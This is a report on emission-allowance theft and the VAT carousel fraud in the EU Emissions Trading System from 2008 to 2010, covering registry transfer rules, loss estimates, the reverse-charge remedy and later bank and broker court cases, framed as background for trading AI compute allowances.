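# Registry fraud and allowance theft in the EU Emissions Trading System, and what they teach about compute allowances

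## How allowances were held and transferred before 2012

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) caps greenhouse gas emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets firms trade the right to emit. Between 2008 and 2011, criminals used it to evade billions of euros in value added tax, and thieves stole millions of emission allowances from other people's accounts. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would let states and firms trade compute allowances, each permitting its holder to own or use a set amount of AI computing capacity. Such trade would need a trustworthy record of who holds what, and the EU carbon market is a large example of such a record under attack. This report examines how the attacks worked and how much of the experience would apply to compute allowances.

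### The yearly cycle

Directive 2003/87/EC, the law that founded the market, defines an emission allowance (EUA) as "an allowance to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent during a specified period". *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on a theft of allowances, sets out this definition and the market's other basic rules. An allowance exists only as an entry in an electronic account, so whoever controls the account controls the allowance.

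For the years 2008 to 2012, the member states set the cap. Each government drew up a national allocation plan, which fixed the total number of allowances and the share of each installation (a single power station, refinery or cement works). The European Commission, the EU's executive, could reject the plan. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2216/2004* (2004) set the detailed rules for accounts and transfers. Under it, each state's registry administrator created the allowances for all five years by 28 February 2008 and placed them in the state's own account. By 28 February of each year, the administrator then moved that year's share into the accounts of the firms that operated the installations.

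The operator of a cement works, for example, received its 2009 allowances by 28 February 2009 and could buy or sell allowances at any time afterwards. Early in 2010 an independent verifier certified the works' 2009 emissions. If that figure was still missing on 1 April, the administrator blocked all sales from the operator's account until it arrived. By 30 April 2010 the operator had to surrender one allowance for each tonne emitted in 2009, and on 30 June the administrator cancelled the surrendered allowances so that nobody could use them again.

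An operator received its 2010 allowances two months before it had to surrender allowances for its 2009 emissions, and it could use the new ones to cover the old emissions. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* that an operator that still fell short paid €100 for each missing tonne and also owed the allowance. They examined 2.8 million registry records from 2005 to 2022 and found that operators' net purchases in April were nearly eighteen times those of a typical month. About 37% of operators did not trade at all in a given year. This timing was useful to a thief because large balances arrived on a published date, in accounts whose owners often had no reason to look at them until April.

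### National registries and a central log

Before 2012, each EU member state ran its own registry of allowances, an online database of accounts, and appointed a national administrator to open accounts and deal with their holders. The Commission ran one further registry for the EU itself. The Community Independent Transaction Log (CITL), a separate central record, automatically checked every transfer. A central administrator designated by the Commission operated the log. In 2012, the single Union Registry replaced the national registries.

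The United Nations kept a second log to check transfers between national emissions budgets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Each allowance for 2008 to 2012 was also a unit of its country's Kyoto budget, because the administrator made allowances by adding an extra element to the codes of these units. A sale from Germany to France therefore also moved part of Germany's budget to France. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 994/2008* (2008) set 1 December 2008 as the latest date for linking the national registries, the CITL and the UN log.

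The registries held two main kinds of private account. An operator holding account belonged to one installation and came with its emissions permit. Anyone else could apply for a person holding account, because the directive provides that "any person may hold allowances". Banks and brokers used these accounts, and private individuals could too. The 2004 regulation did not require applicants to be resident in the country or to have any business with emissions, and it allowed one person up to 99 such accounts in each registry.

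Every allowance carried a unique code made up of letters for the issuing country, digits for the type of unit and the trading period, and a serial number of up to fifteen digits. Registries transferred allowances in blocks, identifying each block by its first and last numbers and splitting it whenever a holder passed on only part of it. An investigator with access to the logs could use the codes to trace a block from account to account.

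Few people had access to an allowance's transaction history. The regulation made all holdings and transactions confidential, and it barred the registries and the transaction log from requiring account holders to report prices. A buyer could read the serial numbers of the allowances it received but had no right to look up the accounts they had passed through. Buyers also had little commercial reason to care, since every allowance covered one tonne whatever its serial number.

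### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a firm with an account in the German registry sold 50,000 allowances to a firm with an account in the French registry. Under the 2004 regulation, once the UN log was connected, the transfer worked as follows.

1. The seller's authorised representative, a named individual with power to act on the account, opened the German registry's website in an ordinary browser and entered a username and password.
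2. The representative asked for a transfer of 50,000 allowances and gave the number of the French account.
3. The German registry ran its own automatic checks, gave the transaction a unique code and sent a proposal to the UN log, which passed it on to the CITL.
4. The two logs checked the proposal. If either found what the regulation calls a discrepancy, it returned a numbered response code, and the German administrator had to end the process and tell the account holder.
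5. If neither log found one, they informed the French registry. It entered the allowances in the buyer's account and confirmed to both logs that it had done so. At that moment the transfer became final.

The transfer depended on the fourth step, a set of checks listed by the European Commission. The first group tested whether the message really came from the registry named as its sender, whether that registry ran the right software version and whether the data were in the right format. The second group tested whether the sending account held the allowances in question, whether both accounts existed, whether they were in the registries stated and whether the sending account was blocked because of missing emissions figures. Further checks depended on the type of transaction. For example, the CITL blocked further trading of allowances from a period that had closed.

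All of these tests compare an order with the rules and existing records. They catch attempts to send allowances that the account does not hold, or to send the same ones twice, but they cannot detect an impostor. If a thief logged in with a stolen password and ordered the same 50,000 allowances sent to the same French account, the log would receive a message identical to the legitimate one. The European Commission's table of response codes has no code for a stolen or disputed allowance, or for an order from somebody with no right to give it.

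The periodic reconciliation had the same limit. The central administrator compared the holdings in each registry account with the log's copy, and an unresolved mismatch blocked all further transactions in the allowances concerned. This guarded against faulty software and against an insider who altered one database. But a theft through the ordinary login changed both records in the same way, so the comparison showed no mismatch.

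Registries had to prove their identity to the logs with digital certificates, which are far harder to steal or guess than a password. But a person starting a transfer needed only a username and password.

### Opening an account and logging in

National administrators had to establish who was behind an account, and the common rules gave them little guidance. An applicant for a person holding account had to supply a name, address, telephone and fax numbers and an e-mail address, along with "evidence to support the identity" of the applicant and the account's representatives. The European Commission did not specify what counted as evidence, so one administrator could insist on a certified passport copy and an extract from the company register, while another could accept a scan sent by e-mail. Administrators could ask for any further information they reasonably required, but they had to open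 the account within ten days of receiving the application.

The central log also checked new accounts, but again only for the form of the data. It rejected an application that named the same person as both first and second representative, or that gave a postcode in the wrong format, but it could not check whether the person existed.

Denmark became notorious because its registry administrators opened accounts for foreign applicants with hardly any check on who they were. By the end of 2009, the Danish registry had more than a thousand accounts, far more than a country with a few hundred regulated installations needed. This weakness affected the whole system because an account in any national registry could receive allowances from all the others. A criminal could enter the market through the registry with the laxest checks, so stricter checks elsewhere did little to keep criminals out.

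An applicant refused by one country could also apply in another, and the 2004 text did not oblige administrators to warn each other. The version in force after an amendment of October 2010, which the CJEU quotes, obliges them to share the names of people they have refused. The same amendment lengthened the application form. The list of account details published by the European Commission (2011) includes a company registration number, a VAT number and, for individuals, a date and place of birth. The original list required none of these, although a VAT number is an obvious thing to ask a trader for to guard against tax fraud.

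Login rules varied in the same way. The 2004 regulation required a username and password and left any additional security to each administrator's discretion. If the username and password matched, the administrator could treat whoever had typed them as the registered representative, until the real representative reported that the password was no longer safe. This rule was workable for an office that handled thousands of routine requests, but it meant that an administrator who carried out a thief's order had followed the regulation, and that in practice the victim had to discover the intrusion.

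Every account had a primary representative and a secondary one who served as a substitute, and either could order a transfer alone. Member states could let account holders name an additional representative who had to agree to each transfer. A firm had this safeguard only if its member state offered it and the firm chose to use it.

This looseness was arguably reasonable, because the system began in 2005 with small volumes and its users were mostly industrial firms meeting a legal duty. States were free to adopt stronger security, but not all of them did. According to the European Commission's *About the Union Registry*, in early 2011 the Commission suspended each national registry until it met minimum security requirements.

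### Spot trade and the size of the market

By then the allowances in these accounts were worth a great deal of money. From 2008 to 2012 states issued roughly two billion allowances a year. The price came close to €30 in mid-2008, fell to about €8 in February 2009 as the recession cut industrial output, and then stayed mostly between €12 and €17 until mid-2011, before falling to around €7 at the end of that year. Because the same allowance could change hands many times, turnover was much larger than supply. It grew from about three billion allowances in 2008, worth roughly $100 billion, to nearly eight billion in 2011, worth roughly $150 billion. A single request on a website could transfer one million allowances, worth €15 million at a price of €15 each.

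Much of this turnover was in futures, contracts that fix a price now for delivery on a later date, usually in December. Spot trades, which are paid for and delivered at once or within days, were more useful to criminals. A seller needed allowances in an account, a buyer, and a bank account to receive the money. Allowances needed no lorry, warehouse or customs declaration, and they could cross several borders in an afternoon. Buyers were easy to find because all allowances for the period were interchangeable and thousands of operators had to obtain them by a fixed date.

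Registry administrators had to keep their sites open day and night and could not charge for transfers. The 2004 registry regulation set no waiting period between an order and its execution, so allowances could reach a new account within minutes of a thief logging in. A firm that checked its balance once a week might find that its allowances had already passed through accounts in three countries and that the thief's first buyer had paid.

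Reversing a transfer was much harder than making one. The regulation allowed reversal when a transfer had stalled halfway and left inconsistent records in the registries and the log, but it had no procedure for undoing a completed transfer that the account holder had never ordered. An administrator could suspend a representative's password on reasonable grounds for suspicion, and could close access to the whole registry if a security breach threatened the system. These powers could prevent further transfers but could not return allowances that had already been transferred.

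## The VAT carousel fraud of 2008 to 2010

The first large crime in the allowance market was tax fraud. Between 2008 and 2010, criminals bought allowances, resold them and kept the value added tax (VAT) that their buyers had paid on top of the price. National treasuries lost the money. The fraud involved no stolen passwords, and the registries worked as designed.

### VAT on sales between countries

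VAT is a tax on consumption that businesses collect in stages. Each firm adds VAT to its sales, deducts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers and sends the tax office the difference. At a rate of 20%, a wholesaler that buys goods for €100 plus €20 VAT and sells them for €150 plus €30 VAT owes €10. A firm that has paid more VAT than it has collected gets a refund. Only the final consumer, who cannot deduct anything, bears the tax.

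When a business sells to a business in another EU country, the seller charges no VAT, and the buyer declares the tax in its own country. If the buyer can deduct the tax in full, it subtracts the same amount in the same return and owes no net VAT on the purchase.

This rule covered allowances because tax authorities generally counted them as services. A research note of the CJEU lists fifteen states, among them Germany, France, Denmark and Italy, that classed them under the VAT Directive's heading for licences and similar rights. Sales between firms in the same country carried VAT as usual. Revenue (2010), the Irish tax authority, described this split in the Irish rules, which lasted until April 2010.

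A firm could therefore buy allowances from abroad without paying VAT, then sell them in its own country with VAT added. It held the tax until its next return was due, typically after a month or a quarter. A firm that collects VAT and disappears before paying it to the tax authority is called a missing trader.

### One round of the carousel

Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and the market price is €13 per allowance.

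1. A trader buys 100,000 allowances from a firm abroad for €1,300,000. The seller charges no VAT.
2. The trader sells them to a buyer in its own country for €1,290,000, or €12.90 each, and adds €258,000 VAT. The buyer pays €1,548,000.
3. The trader disappears without paying the €258,000 to the state. It lost €10,000 on the allowances, so it keeps €248,000.
4. The buyer sells the allowances abroad for €1,300,000. It charges no VAT on this sale, so it has nothing to set against the €258,000 it paid, and it reclaims that sum from the state.

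The state has refunded €258,000 that it never received. The trader has gained €248,000 and the buyer €10,000, which together make up the state's loss.

The trader sells below the market price to find a buyer quickly. It still profits at any price above about €10.83, because the buyer's payment including VAT then exceeds the €1,300,000 that the trader spent. A seller who regularly undercut the market was therefore a warning sign, although an honest buyer might have seen only a bargain.

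If the buyer is a power company that keeps the allowances for its own emissions, the state still loses €258,000, but only once, when the company deducts that sum from the VAT it owes on its electricity sales. In a carousel, the foreign firm that made the first sale buys the allowances back and sells them again to the same trader or a replacement. By the sixth round, the stolen tax exceeds the market value of the allowances. Ten rounds cost the state €2,580,000, of which the missing traders keep €2,480,000, and the same 100,000 allowances can then be sold again.

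The need for cash limited how fast the scheme could run. In each round the buyer pays €1,548,000, receives €1,300,000 and waits for its €258,000 VAT refund. A large firm that owed VAT on other business could instead deduct that amount from its next VAT payment, which made such firms useful as buyers. Some of them knew or should have known what they were taking part in, and several banks and brokers later faced court cases. Other firms often stood between the missing trader and the final buyer. They charged and paid their VAT correctly, so an inspector who examined the last sale would find its paperwork in order.

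### Why allowances suited the fraud

Before 2008, this fraud usually involved mobile phones and computer chips, which are small and expensive. Europol's Rafael Rondelez explained in Green Left's *Europe* (2010) that traders in physical goods had to prove the goods had moved from one member state to another. An inspector could check the transport papers and open the boxes, which was impossible with allowances.

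Because allowances needed no transport, a ring could also complete more rounds before the tax fell due. If a consignment of phones takes a week to complete the circle, a ring can manage about thirteen rounds in a quarter and, at €258,000 a round, steal about €3.4 million. Allowances could complete the circle in a day, so a ring running one round per working day would steal nearly €17 million in the same quarter with a stock worth €1.3 million.

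Allowances were also easier to resell than phones, because they did not age or come in different models. Lax checks in some registries made it easy for a ring to open accounts.

Criminals may also have turned to allowances because of a tax change in the United Kingdom. Carousel fraud in phones and chips had been especially costly there, and in June 2007 the country changed its VAT rules for those goods. Suspicious trading in allowances began the following year.

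### A correct record of fraudulent trade

One round of the example takes three registry transfers, so ten rounds take thirty, all of them valid. In each, the sender owns the allowances and orders the transfer itself, the receiving account exists, and both parties want the transaction. There was no reason for the transaction log to reject any of these transfers, and its record of who held the allowances was always accurate. The fraud was the failure to pay the VAT owed to the tax office, and the registries did not record VAT debts.

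For the same reason, the fraud left no defect in the allowances. An operator could buy allowances that had been around a carousel ten times and surrender them like any others. No previous holder wanted them back, and cancelling them would have punished the current holder without recovering any tax.

The log contained traces of the scheme. Anyone looking for such patterns would have noticed a block of serial numbers that kept returning to the same account, or a new account with no installation through which millions of allowances passed in a week. These patterns justified an inquiry but did not prove fraud, because honest dealers also buy and sell the same allowances repeatedly. To prove fraud, an investigator needed the invoices and VAT returns, which the registries did not hold. Until late 2010, the registries did not have to ask for the VAT number that would have matched an account with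 a tax file.

### The surge in trading

The fraud was easier to see in trading volume across the whole market. *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage*, a statement issued by the EU police agency Europol on 9 December 2009, dates the first signs to late 2008, when several trading platforms saw an unprecedented rise in volume. Volume peaked in May 2009, with several hundred million allowances traded in countries such as France and Denmark. Together these two countries issued only about 160 million allowances a year to their own installations.

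Some of the rise had innocent causes. The recession left many factories with allowances they no longer needed and could sell for cash. The usual rush before the April surrender deadline also added to volume, but it should have died down in May, when volume peaked.

The fall in trading after governments changed the tax is stronger evidence. According to the news report *Breaking News* (2009), Europol said that volume in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom fell by up to 90% after each country changed its VAT rules. Removing the tax gives an honest firm hardly any reason to trade less, because the firm deducts the VAT it pays, but it takes away a missing trader's whole income. The fall is therefore a rough measure of how much trade depended on the fraud.

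Europol also estimated that fraud had caused up to 90% of total market volume in some countries. This figure matches the fall in volume, which suggests that the estimate is largely based on that fall. If so, it probably somewhat overstates criminal trade, because honest dealers who had resold the rings' allowances also lost business, and some trade moved to other countries. The figure was also a maximum for the worst-affected national markets and did not describe the European market as a whole, where most trade was in futures.

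### How much the states lost

Europol put the tax loss at approximately €5 billion over the eighteen months before its statement, but the statement's headline gave "more than 5 billion". Seager (2009), reporting for the *Guardian*, wrote of at least €5 billion. A year later, Eurasia Review's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits* carried an agency report of a new Europol announcement that gave €5 billion as the loss for 2010. The fraud is unlikely to have cost the same round sum in two periods, so the later report probably repeats the old estimate with a new date.

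Market analysts doubted the €5 billion loss estimate from the start. CEEP's *How Bad is Climate Trading Fraud?* (2010), a digest of energy news, describes the objection of New Energy Finance, a research firm. With a VAT rate of 17% and an average price of €15.80, each fraudulent sale of one allowance cost a state about €2.69. A loss of €5 billion would require about 1.9 billion such sales, or 27% of the roughly seven billion allowances traded in the period. New Energy Finance estimated that about 400 million of the allowances traded in 2009 may have been fraudulent, around 7% of the market. At the same price and tax rate, that would mean a loss of about €1.1 billion.

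Europol's figure implies even more trading once the whole carousel is counted, because only one of the three sales in each round carries the stolen tax. If the market statistics captured every sale, 1.9 billion taxed sales would come with 3.8 billion untaxed ones, and carousels would have made up about four fifths of all trading, including futures. That share is hard to believe, but the statistics may have missed many private deals, and a ring didn't need to use an exchange for every step.

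In its annual report for 2012, however, France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, put the loss to the French treasury alone at about €1.6 billion between the autumn of 2008 and June 2009. At the French VAT rate of 19.6% and a price of about €13 per allowance, that implies taxed sales of some 630 million allowances, more than New Energy Finance estimated for the whole of Europe in 2009. Part of the French fraud took place in 2008, but trading was heaviest in the spring of 2009. If the French auditors were even roughly right, New Energy Finance's estimate was too low.

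The French figure is reasonably consistent with Europol's total of €5 billion. France would account for about a third of the loss, which is plausible for a country with a large spot exchange, and all other countries for the remaining €3.4 billion. That remainder is the least certain part of the estimate. Good evidence supports a loss of several billion euros across Europe, but €5 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

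Such uncertainty is normal for VAT fraud, because a missing trader files no return and investigators have to infer what it owed. Infobae's *La Eurocámara pide reforzar los controles contra el fraude del IVA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament was still using estimates of €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year for losses from VAT fraud, mostly on trade between member states.

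### Removing the tax from the price

Governments could stop the fraud by making sure that no seller held the tax. EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions* names France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain as the countries that had changed their rules by December 2009. They did not all use the same method.

France exempted trade in allowances from VAT in June 2009. A seller of an exempt service charges no VAT but cannot deduct the VAT on the costs of providing it. The United Kingdom introduced a zero rate, as Accountancy Age's *EU introduce reverse VAT for carbon trading* (2009) reported. Zero-rated sales remain formally taxable at 0%, so the seller can still reclaim the VAT on costs such as office rent or computers. Both methods left the missing trader with no VAT to collect. But both were stopgaps, because the common VAT rules gave states little freedom to exempt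 or zero-rate a new category on their own.

The lasting remedy was to extend the reverse charge, which makes the buyer account for the VAT, from cross-border sales to domestic ones. The European Commission proposed this for the whole EU on 29 September 2009, and the Council of the EU (2010) adopted it on 16 March 2010 as Directive 2010/23/EU. According to the European Parliament's *Value added tax (VAT)*, a summary of the law, member states could choose to apply the reverse charge to allowances until 30 June 2015, but those that did had to keep it for at least two years.

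As in the earlier example, the trader buys 100,000 allowances for €1,300,000 and sells them for €1,290,000, but this time the buyer pays no VAT to the trader. The buyer enters €258,000 in its return as tax due and deducts the same amount as tax on a purchase, so it has no refund to claim when it sells abroad.

| | Ordinary VAT | Reverse charge |
|---|---|---|
| Trader pays the foreign seller | €1,300,000 | €1,300,000 |
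| Trader receives from the buyer | €1,548,000 | €1,290,000 |
| Trader's result if it disappears | gain of €248,000 | loss of €10,000 |
| VAT the buyer owes on the purchase | €0 | €258,000 |
| VAT the buyer deducts | €258,000 | €258,000 |
| Refund from the state | €258,000 | €0 |
| Loss to the state | €258,000 | €0 |

The trader can still disappear, but it would have no tax to steal. Its discount would then be a loss, adding up to €100,000 over ten rounds.

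States gave up very little revenue for this protection. Almost all buyers of allowances were businesses that deducted the VAT they paid, so in an honest market these deductions offset the tax that sellers paid in. States collected VAT later, when power companies charged it on their customers' bills. Charging VAT on allowances had therefore raised almost no revenue, while allowing thieves to steal the tax on domestic sales.

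A drawback of the reverse charge is that the state can lose the whole tax if the last firm in a chain fails to pay. Under ordinary VAT, each firm pays part of the tax, so the state would lose only the last firm's part. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, raised this objection in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026), though she supported the measure as a temporary one. The risk is greater for phones, which shops sell to consumers, than for allowances, whose last buyers are mostly large industrial firms with permits and fixed sites.

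### How the fraud moved

Each country that changed its rules protected only its own treasury. The fraud was easy to move because the tax on a sale depended on where the trading firms were established, not on which registry held their accounts. A ring that could no longer steal French VAT could keep using the same registry accounts and allowances, and needed only a company with a VAT number in a country that still taxed domestic sales in the ordinary way.

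Fraudsters could still find such countries for a long time. Denmark, whose registry had admitted so many foreign traders, acted only in December 2009. Seager reported that its government rushed through an emergency law just before the Copenhagen climate summit. Ireland introduced the reverse charge for domestic sales on 8 April 2010, ten months after the French exemption, and Germany did so in July 2010.

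Late that year, the Italian power exchange stopped all trading in carbon credits, according to the agency report in Eurasia Review. A few weeks later, on 17 December, the authorities raided about 150 companies in eight Italian regions. Across Europe, police had searched several hundred offices and arrested more than 100 people during 2010. We would expect this sequence if fraud rings moved to the countries that still taxed sales, but it does not prove that the same people were behind the Italian trades.

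International Business Times' *Carbon fraud causes 5 billion euro tax loss* reported Europol's warning in December 2009 that the fraud could soon spread to gas and electricity. Wholesale traders in these markets can buy and sell large quantities many times before anyone uses the gas or power, without having to handle it themselves.

In 2013, a further EU directive lengthened the list of goods and services to which states could apply the reverse charge. Europex's *Domestic reverse charge mechanism to combat MTIC fraud*, a page by the association of European energy exchanges, describes how states' power to apply it came to cover gas and electricity as well as allowances. In AFME's *Joint Industry Call to Sustain Protections Against VAT Fraud* (2026), industry associations still describe missing-trader fraud as a significant threat to energy and emissions markets and ask the EU to keep the reverse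 charge. They have an interest in the outcome, since a firm that buys from a missing trader may lose its right to deduct the VAT.

In *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism*, an assessment for the European Parliament, Monda and Megne (2026) report that the reverse charge has reduced the risk of fraud in the sectors it covers but may push fraud towards other sectors, products or member states.

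The EU has since created a quick reaction mechanism to speed up its response. It lets a state facing sudden and massive fraud apply the reverse charge to goods or services outside the list, and the Commission then has one month to respond. No state has used it. Monda and Megne explain that tax authorities struggle to gather the required evidence and complete the procedure in time. The carbon fraud took only about six months to grow from its first signs to peak volume, and the directive came ten months after the peak.

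A legal definition can also leave a gap. The power to apply the reverse charge covers allowances under the EU's own trading law, but not those from the separate national system that Germany later created for fuel emissions. Germany needed special permission to apply the reverse charge to these, even though a carousel could use them in exactly the same way. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)294* (2024) proposed extending this permission for two years, until the end of 2026.

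### An optional and temporary rule

The European Court of Auditors examined the trading system in a report of July 2015, five years after the directive. According to a Dutch parliamentarian's summary, reproduced in Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Esther DE LANGE related to 2015/2206(DEC)*, the risk of VAT fraud was still not fully addressed at the time of the audit because a third of the member states (about nine of 28) had not yet passed legislation on the reverse charge.

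A state without the reverse charge was not necessarily exposed to the fraud, because a missing trader had no VAT to collect where none was due. *Fiscal treatment of emission allowances*, which summarises a November 2015 report on the carbon market, says that in 24 member states VAT was due on trades between firms. That is more than the number of states that applied the reverse charge, so sellers in several countries still charged VAT on allowances, and a fraud ring needed only one such country.

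By 2026, 22 of the 27 member states applied the reverse charge to allowances, according to Monda and Megne. This is the most common use of the power. Ireland and Austria are among the 22. Revenue's *Reverse Charge for trading in Greenhouse Gas Emission Allowances* sets out the Irish rules, and a country table in VAT Calc's *Oct 2024* (2024) includes Austria. Every state except Malta uses the reverse charge for at least one category of goods or services, according to SigmaLive's *Κομισιόν* (2026), a Cypriot news report on a survey of member states. Malta is therefore one of the five states that do not apply it to allowances, and the other four use it only for other categories.

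The power was originally due to expire in June 2015, but the EU extended it to December 2018, then to June 2022, and then to 31 December 2026. VATupdate's *Application of optional reverse charge mechanism and the quick reaction mechanism extended* (2022) quotes the June 2022 directive that set the 2026 date.

On 1 October 2026 the Commission proposed another extension, to 30 June 2030. SigmaLive reports that it chose this date because, from July 2030, firms will have to report sales to businesses in other member states digitally and almost in real time, using electronic invoices in a common format. Tax offices should then learn of a large untaxed purchase soon after it happens, instead of waiting for a return that a missing trader never files. In the survey, 24 states said the reverse charge had proved useful against fraud.

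The European Parliament backed the extension on 25 November 2026. Its vote is only advisory, because the Council decides on tax law and must do so unanimously. Unless the Council adopts the extension, the power to apply the reverse charge to allowances under this article ends on 31 December 2026.

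## Banks, brokers and an exchange that handled the carousel trades

Missing traders needed buyers that could pay them the VAT and resell large blocks of allowances at short notice. Banks, brokers and the main spot exchange made this possible. Some noticed early that something was wrong, and courts later had to decide what they should have done.

### BlueNext and the Caisse des Dépôts

The Paris exchange BlueNext was by far the largest market for spot trades. The Caisse des Dépôts et Consignations (CDC), a French public financial institution, kept the national registry and held the bank accounts of BlueNext's clients. It could therefore see both the allowances and the payments for them, though not the sellers' VAT returns.

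According to Cour des comptes' *Synthèses du Rapport public annuel* (2012), a summary of the French audit court's annual report, the CDC and BlueNext both met their duty to report suspicions of money laundering. The CDC sent its first reports to Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, in November 2008. But both institutions kept completing the trades. BlueNext could warn or suspend members but never did, and it halted no transactions before the tax exemption of 11 June 2009. The auditors accepted that a suspicion is not proof, but thought the sums at stake called for further checks.

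Joining the exchange was also too easy. The auditors found gaps in its admission procedure, and the French criminologist Raufer (2018) describes a fraudster who got three companies accredited as brokers without any verification. No outside regulator made up for these weak checks. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, BlueNext reported its futures trades to the financial markets authority but not its spot trades.

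The French state was also slow to act. On 16 February 2009, the director of Tracfin sent the budget and economy ministers a secret note warning of a suspected very large fraud. The official in charge of tax audits never saw it. Tax investigators prioritized gathering evidence of crimes, which takes a long time, and began tax audits only in August, when the fraud in France was over. The auditors estimated that this delay lasted two to three months and cost €600 million to €800 million. That is about 38% to 50% of France's total loss of €1.6 billion.

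BlueNext and the CDC therefore had a partial defence, since they told the state and it failed to act. But BlueNext could have suspended a member itself, without waiting for the government to decide on a tax exemption. The auditors' figures imply that each day of delay cost the treasury €9 million or €10 million.

The main French criminal trials were of people who ran the missing traders. In July 2016 a Paris court sentenced Arnaud Mimran and Marco Mouly each to eight years in prison for a fraud of €283 million, just over a sixth of the French total. The stolen money had left the country long before. Financial Afrik's *Comment le grand banditisme a mis à genoux le marché européen* (2016) describes how the rings sent it to an account in China and got it back through Chinese merchants or as casino chips. A *Parisien* article reproduced in *Mortelles arnaques la taxe carbone* (2017) reports that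 the investigating judges wrote to the justice ministry to complain of obstruction and ask for help.

### The Frankfurt trials

German prosecutors pursued the traders and then staff at Deutsche Bank, which had bought allowances from them. In December 2011, a Frankfurt court sentenced six traders to terms ranging from three years to seven years and ten months. According to DW's *Carbon conspiracy*, the judge, Martin Bach, said the way Deutsche Bank had dealt with some of these men left the door open to tax evasion. The trade newspaper Recharge reported that he also said the bank should have realised what they were doing. Deutsche Bank replied that independent lawyers had so far found no wrongdoing by its employees.

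By April 2015, prosecutors were investigating 26 current or former employees of a "large German bank", 17 on suspicion of tax evasion, five of money laundering and four of attempted obstruction of justice (Carbon Pulse, *German prosecutors charge eight in carbon VAT fraud probe*). Charges followed that August. Chu (2015) reported in *Deutsche Bank shamed again as employees are charged with fraud* that those accused included customer representatives and a member of the bank's tax department. Prosecutors had also investigated two top executives who had signed the bank's VAT statement for 2009, but bank sources told Chu that nobody on the management board was charged.

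On 13 June 2016, Judge Bach's court convicted the former Deutsche Bank employees of taking part in what Bach called a "criminal business model". BloombergQuint's *Seven Ex-Deutsche Bank Managers Guilty in C02 Tax-Fraud Case* puts the tax evaded at €145 million. The main defendant, a former head of department, received three years in prison. Five others received suspended terms of one to two years and fines of €10,000 to €200,000, according to Fin24's *Bank employees convicted in emissions scam* (2016). Reports differ on whether six or seven people were convicted, probably because the seventh received only a conditional fine. DW's *Six Deutsche Bank ex-staff convicted of fraud* (2016) says the international gang behind the trades stole about €850 million. DW later reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice left the three-year sentence in place in 2018.

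### Royal Bank of Scotland's trading desk

The best-known cases in England were civil. When a missing trader collapsed, a liquidator gathered its remaining assets for its creditors. The main creditor was usually HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, so a liquidator who sued a bank or broker was trying to recover stolen VAT from a firm that still had money.

In 2015, the liquidators of ten such companies sued Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), now NatWest Markets, and the firm that employed its emissions traders. They claimed over £83 million. RBS had bought from CarbonDesk, an intermediary, rather than directly from the missing traders. Asplin, Andrews and Birss (2021) explained in *Natwest Markets Plc v Bilta (UK) Ltd ((in Liquidation)) and Others* that a fraudster who could not pass an exchange's membership checks could still reach the market by selling to a genuine member.

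Maitland Chambers' *Bilta (UK) Ltd (In Liquidation) & Ors v (1) NatWest Markets Plc* summarises the High Court's findings of March 2020. By 18 June 2009, the bank's two traders knew that CarbonDesk was a small company that had suddenly begun to sell very large volumes. On 30 June, the leading exchange asked the bank about the surge. The bank's managers decided on 3 July to stop trading emissions with CarbonDesk, but several more trades went through on 6 July. The judge did not believe the traders' claim that they had not known until 1 July that VAT applied to these sales. He held that by 25 June they had deliberately decided to ignore an obvious risk of fraud, and that the bank and their employer were liable for the trades from 26 June to 6 July. He later set damages at £45 million plus interest and costs.

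In May 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside the judgment containing these findings, which the judge had taken 19 months to deliver, and ordered a retrial. Mishcon de Reya's *Justice delayed is justice denied* (2021) explains that the judge had not dealt with evidence that one of the traders had asked about the volumes at a dinner with the head of CarbonDesk and received an answer that satisfied him. If that is true, it is hard to say that the trader avoided asking for fear of the answer. The appeal judges held only that, after such a delay, they could not be confident that the finding was right, and they did not clear the traders. TheHRDIRECTOR's *Both employers of investment bank traders vicariously liable for fraudulent trading* reports that they also ruled that both the bank and the employer would be liable for any wrongdoing by the traders.

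The claim against the bank never went to retrial. The bank's parent, NatWest Group, disclosed in its 2023 accounts that it had reached a settlement in January 2024, but did not say how much it paid. The case therefore ended with no surviving finding of dishonesty.

### Bilta v Tradition Financial Services

The most important ruling came in a claim against a broker, *Bilta (UK) Ltd (in liquidation) and others v Tradition Financial Services Ltd* (Hodge and Briggs, 2025), which the UK Supreme Court decided unanimously on 7 May 2025. Five companies had taken part in a VAT fraud in the summer of 2009 and owed HMRC large sums. Nathanael and Inline were the defaulting traders in the chains at issue, while Bilta, Weston and Vehement took part in chains that led to defaulters. Christopher and Dormon, in *Supreme Court ruling on fraudulent trading liability*, put HMRC's loss in the tens of millions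 of pounds.

Tradition found buyers and sellers, passed prices and quantities between them and earned a commission on the volume traded, without ever owning the allowances. Another firm, SVS Securities, bought the allowances and immediately resold them. The liquidators alleged that Tradition had introduced Nathanael and Inline to SVS knowing that both were trading to amass VAT. They also alleged that Tradition made no genuine checks on its clients, knew that SVS made none either, and invented explanations for the trading that it did not believe.

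Tradition disputed much of this, and no court decided whether it was true. Under a partial settlement, Tradition agreed to pay a fixed sum, without admitting liability, unless it won on the legal questions. The courts therefore assumed the allegations were true and asked whether they would make Tradition liable.

Section 213 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court order "any persons who were knowingly parties" to a company's fraudulent business to contribute to its assets. Tradition argued that this meant only people who managed or controlled the company. Hodge and Briggs disagreed because the words "any persons" have no such limit, while neighbouring sections expressly apply only to directors and other insiders. Parliament had also widened the original rule, which covered only directors, after a committee recommended in 1945 extending it to others who knew of the fraud.

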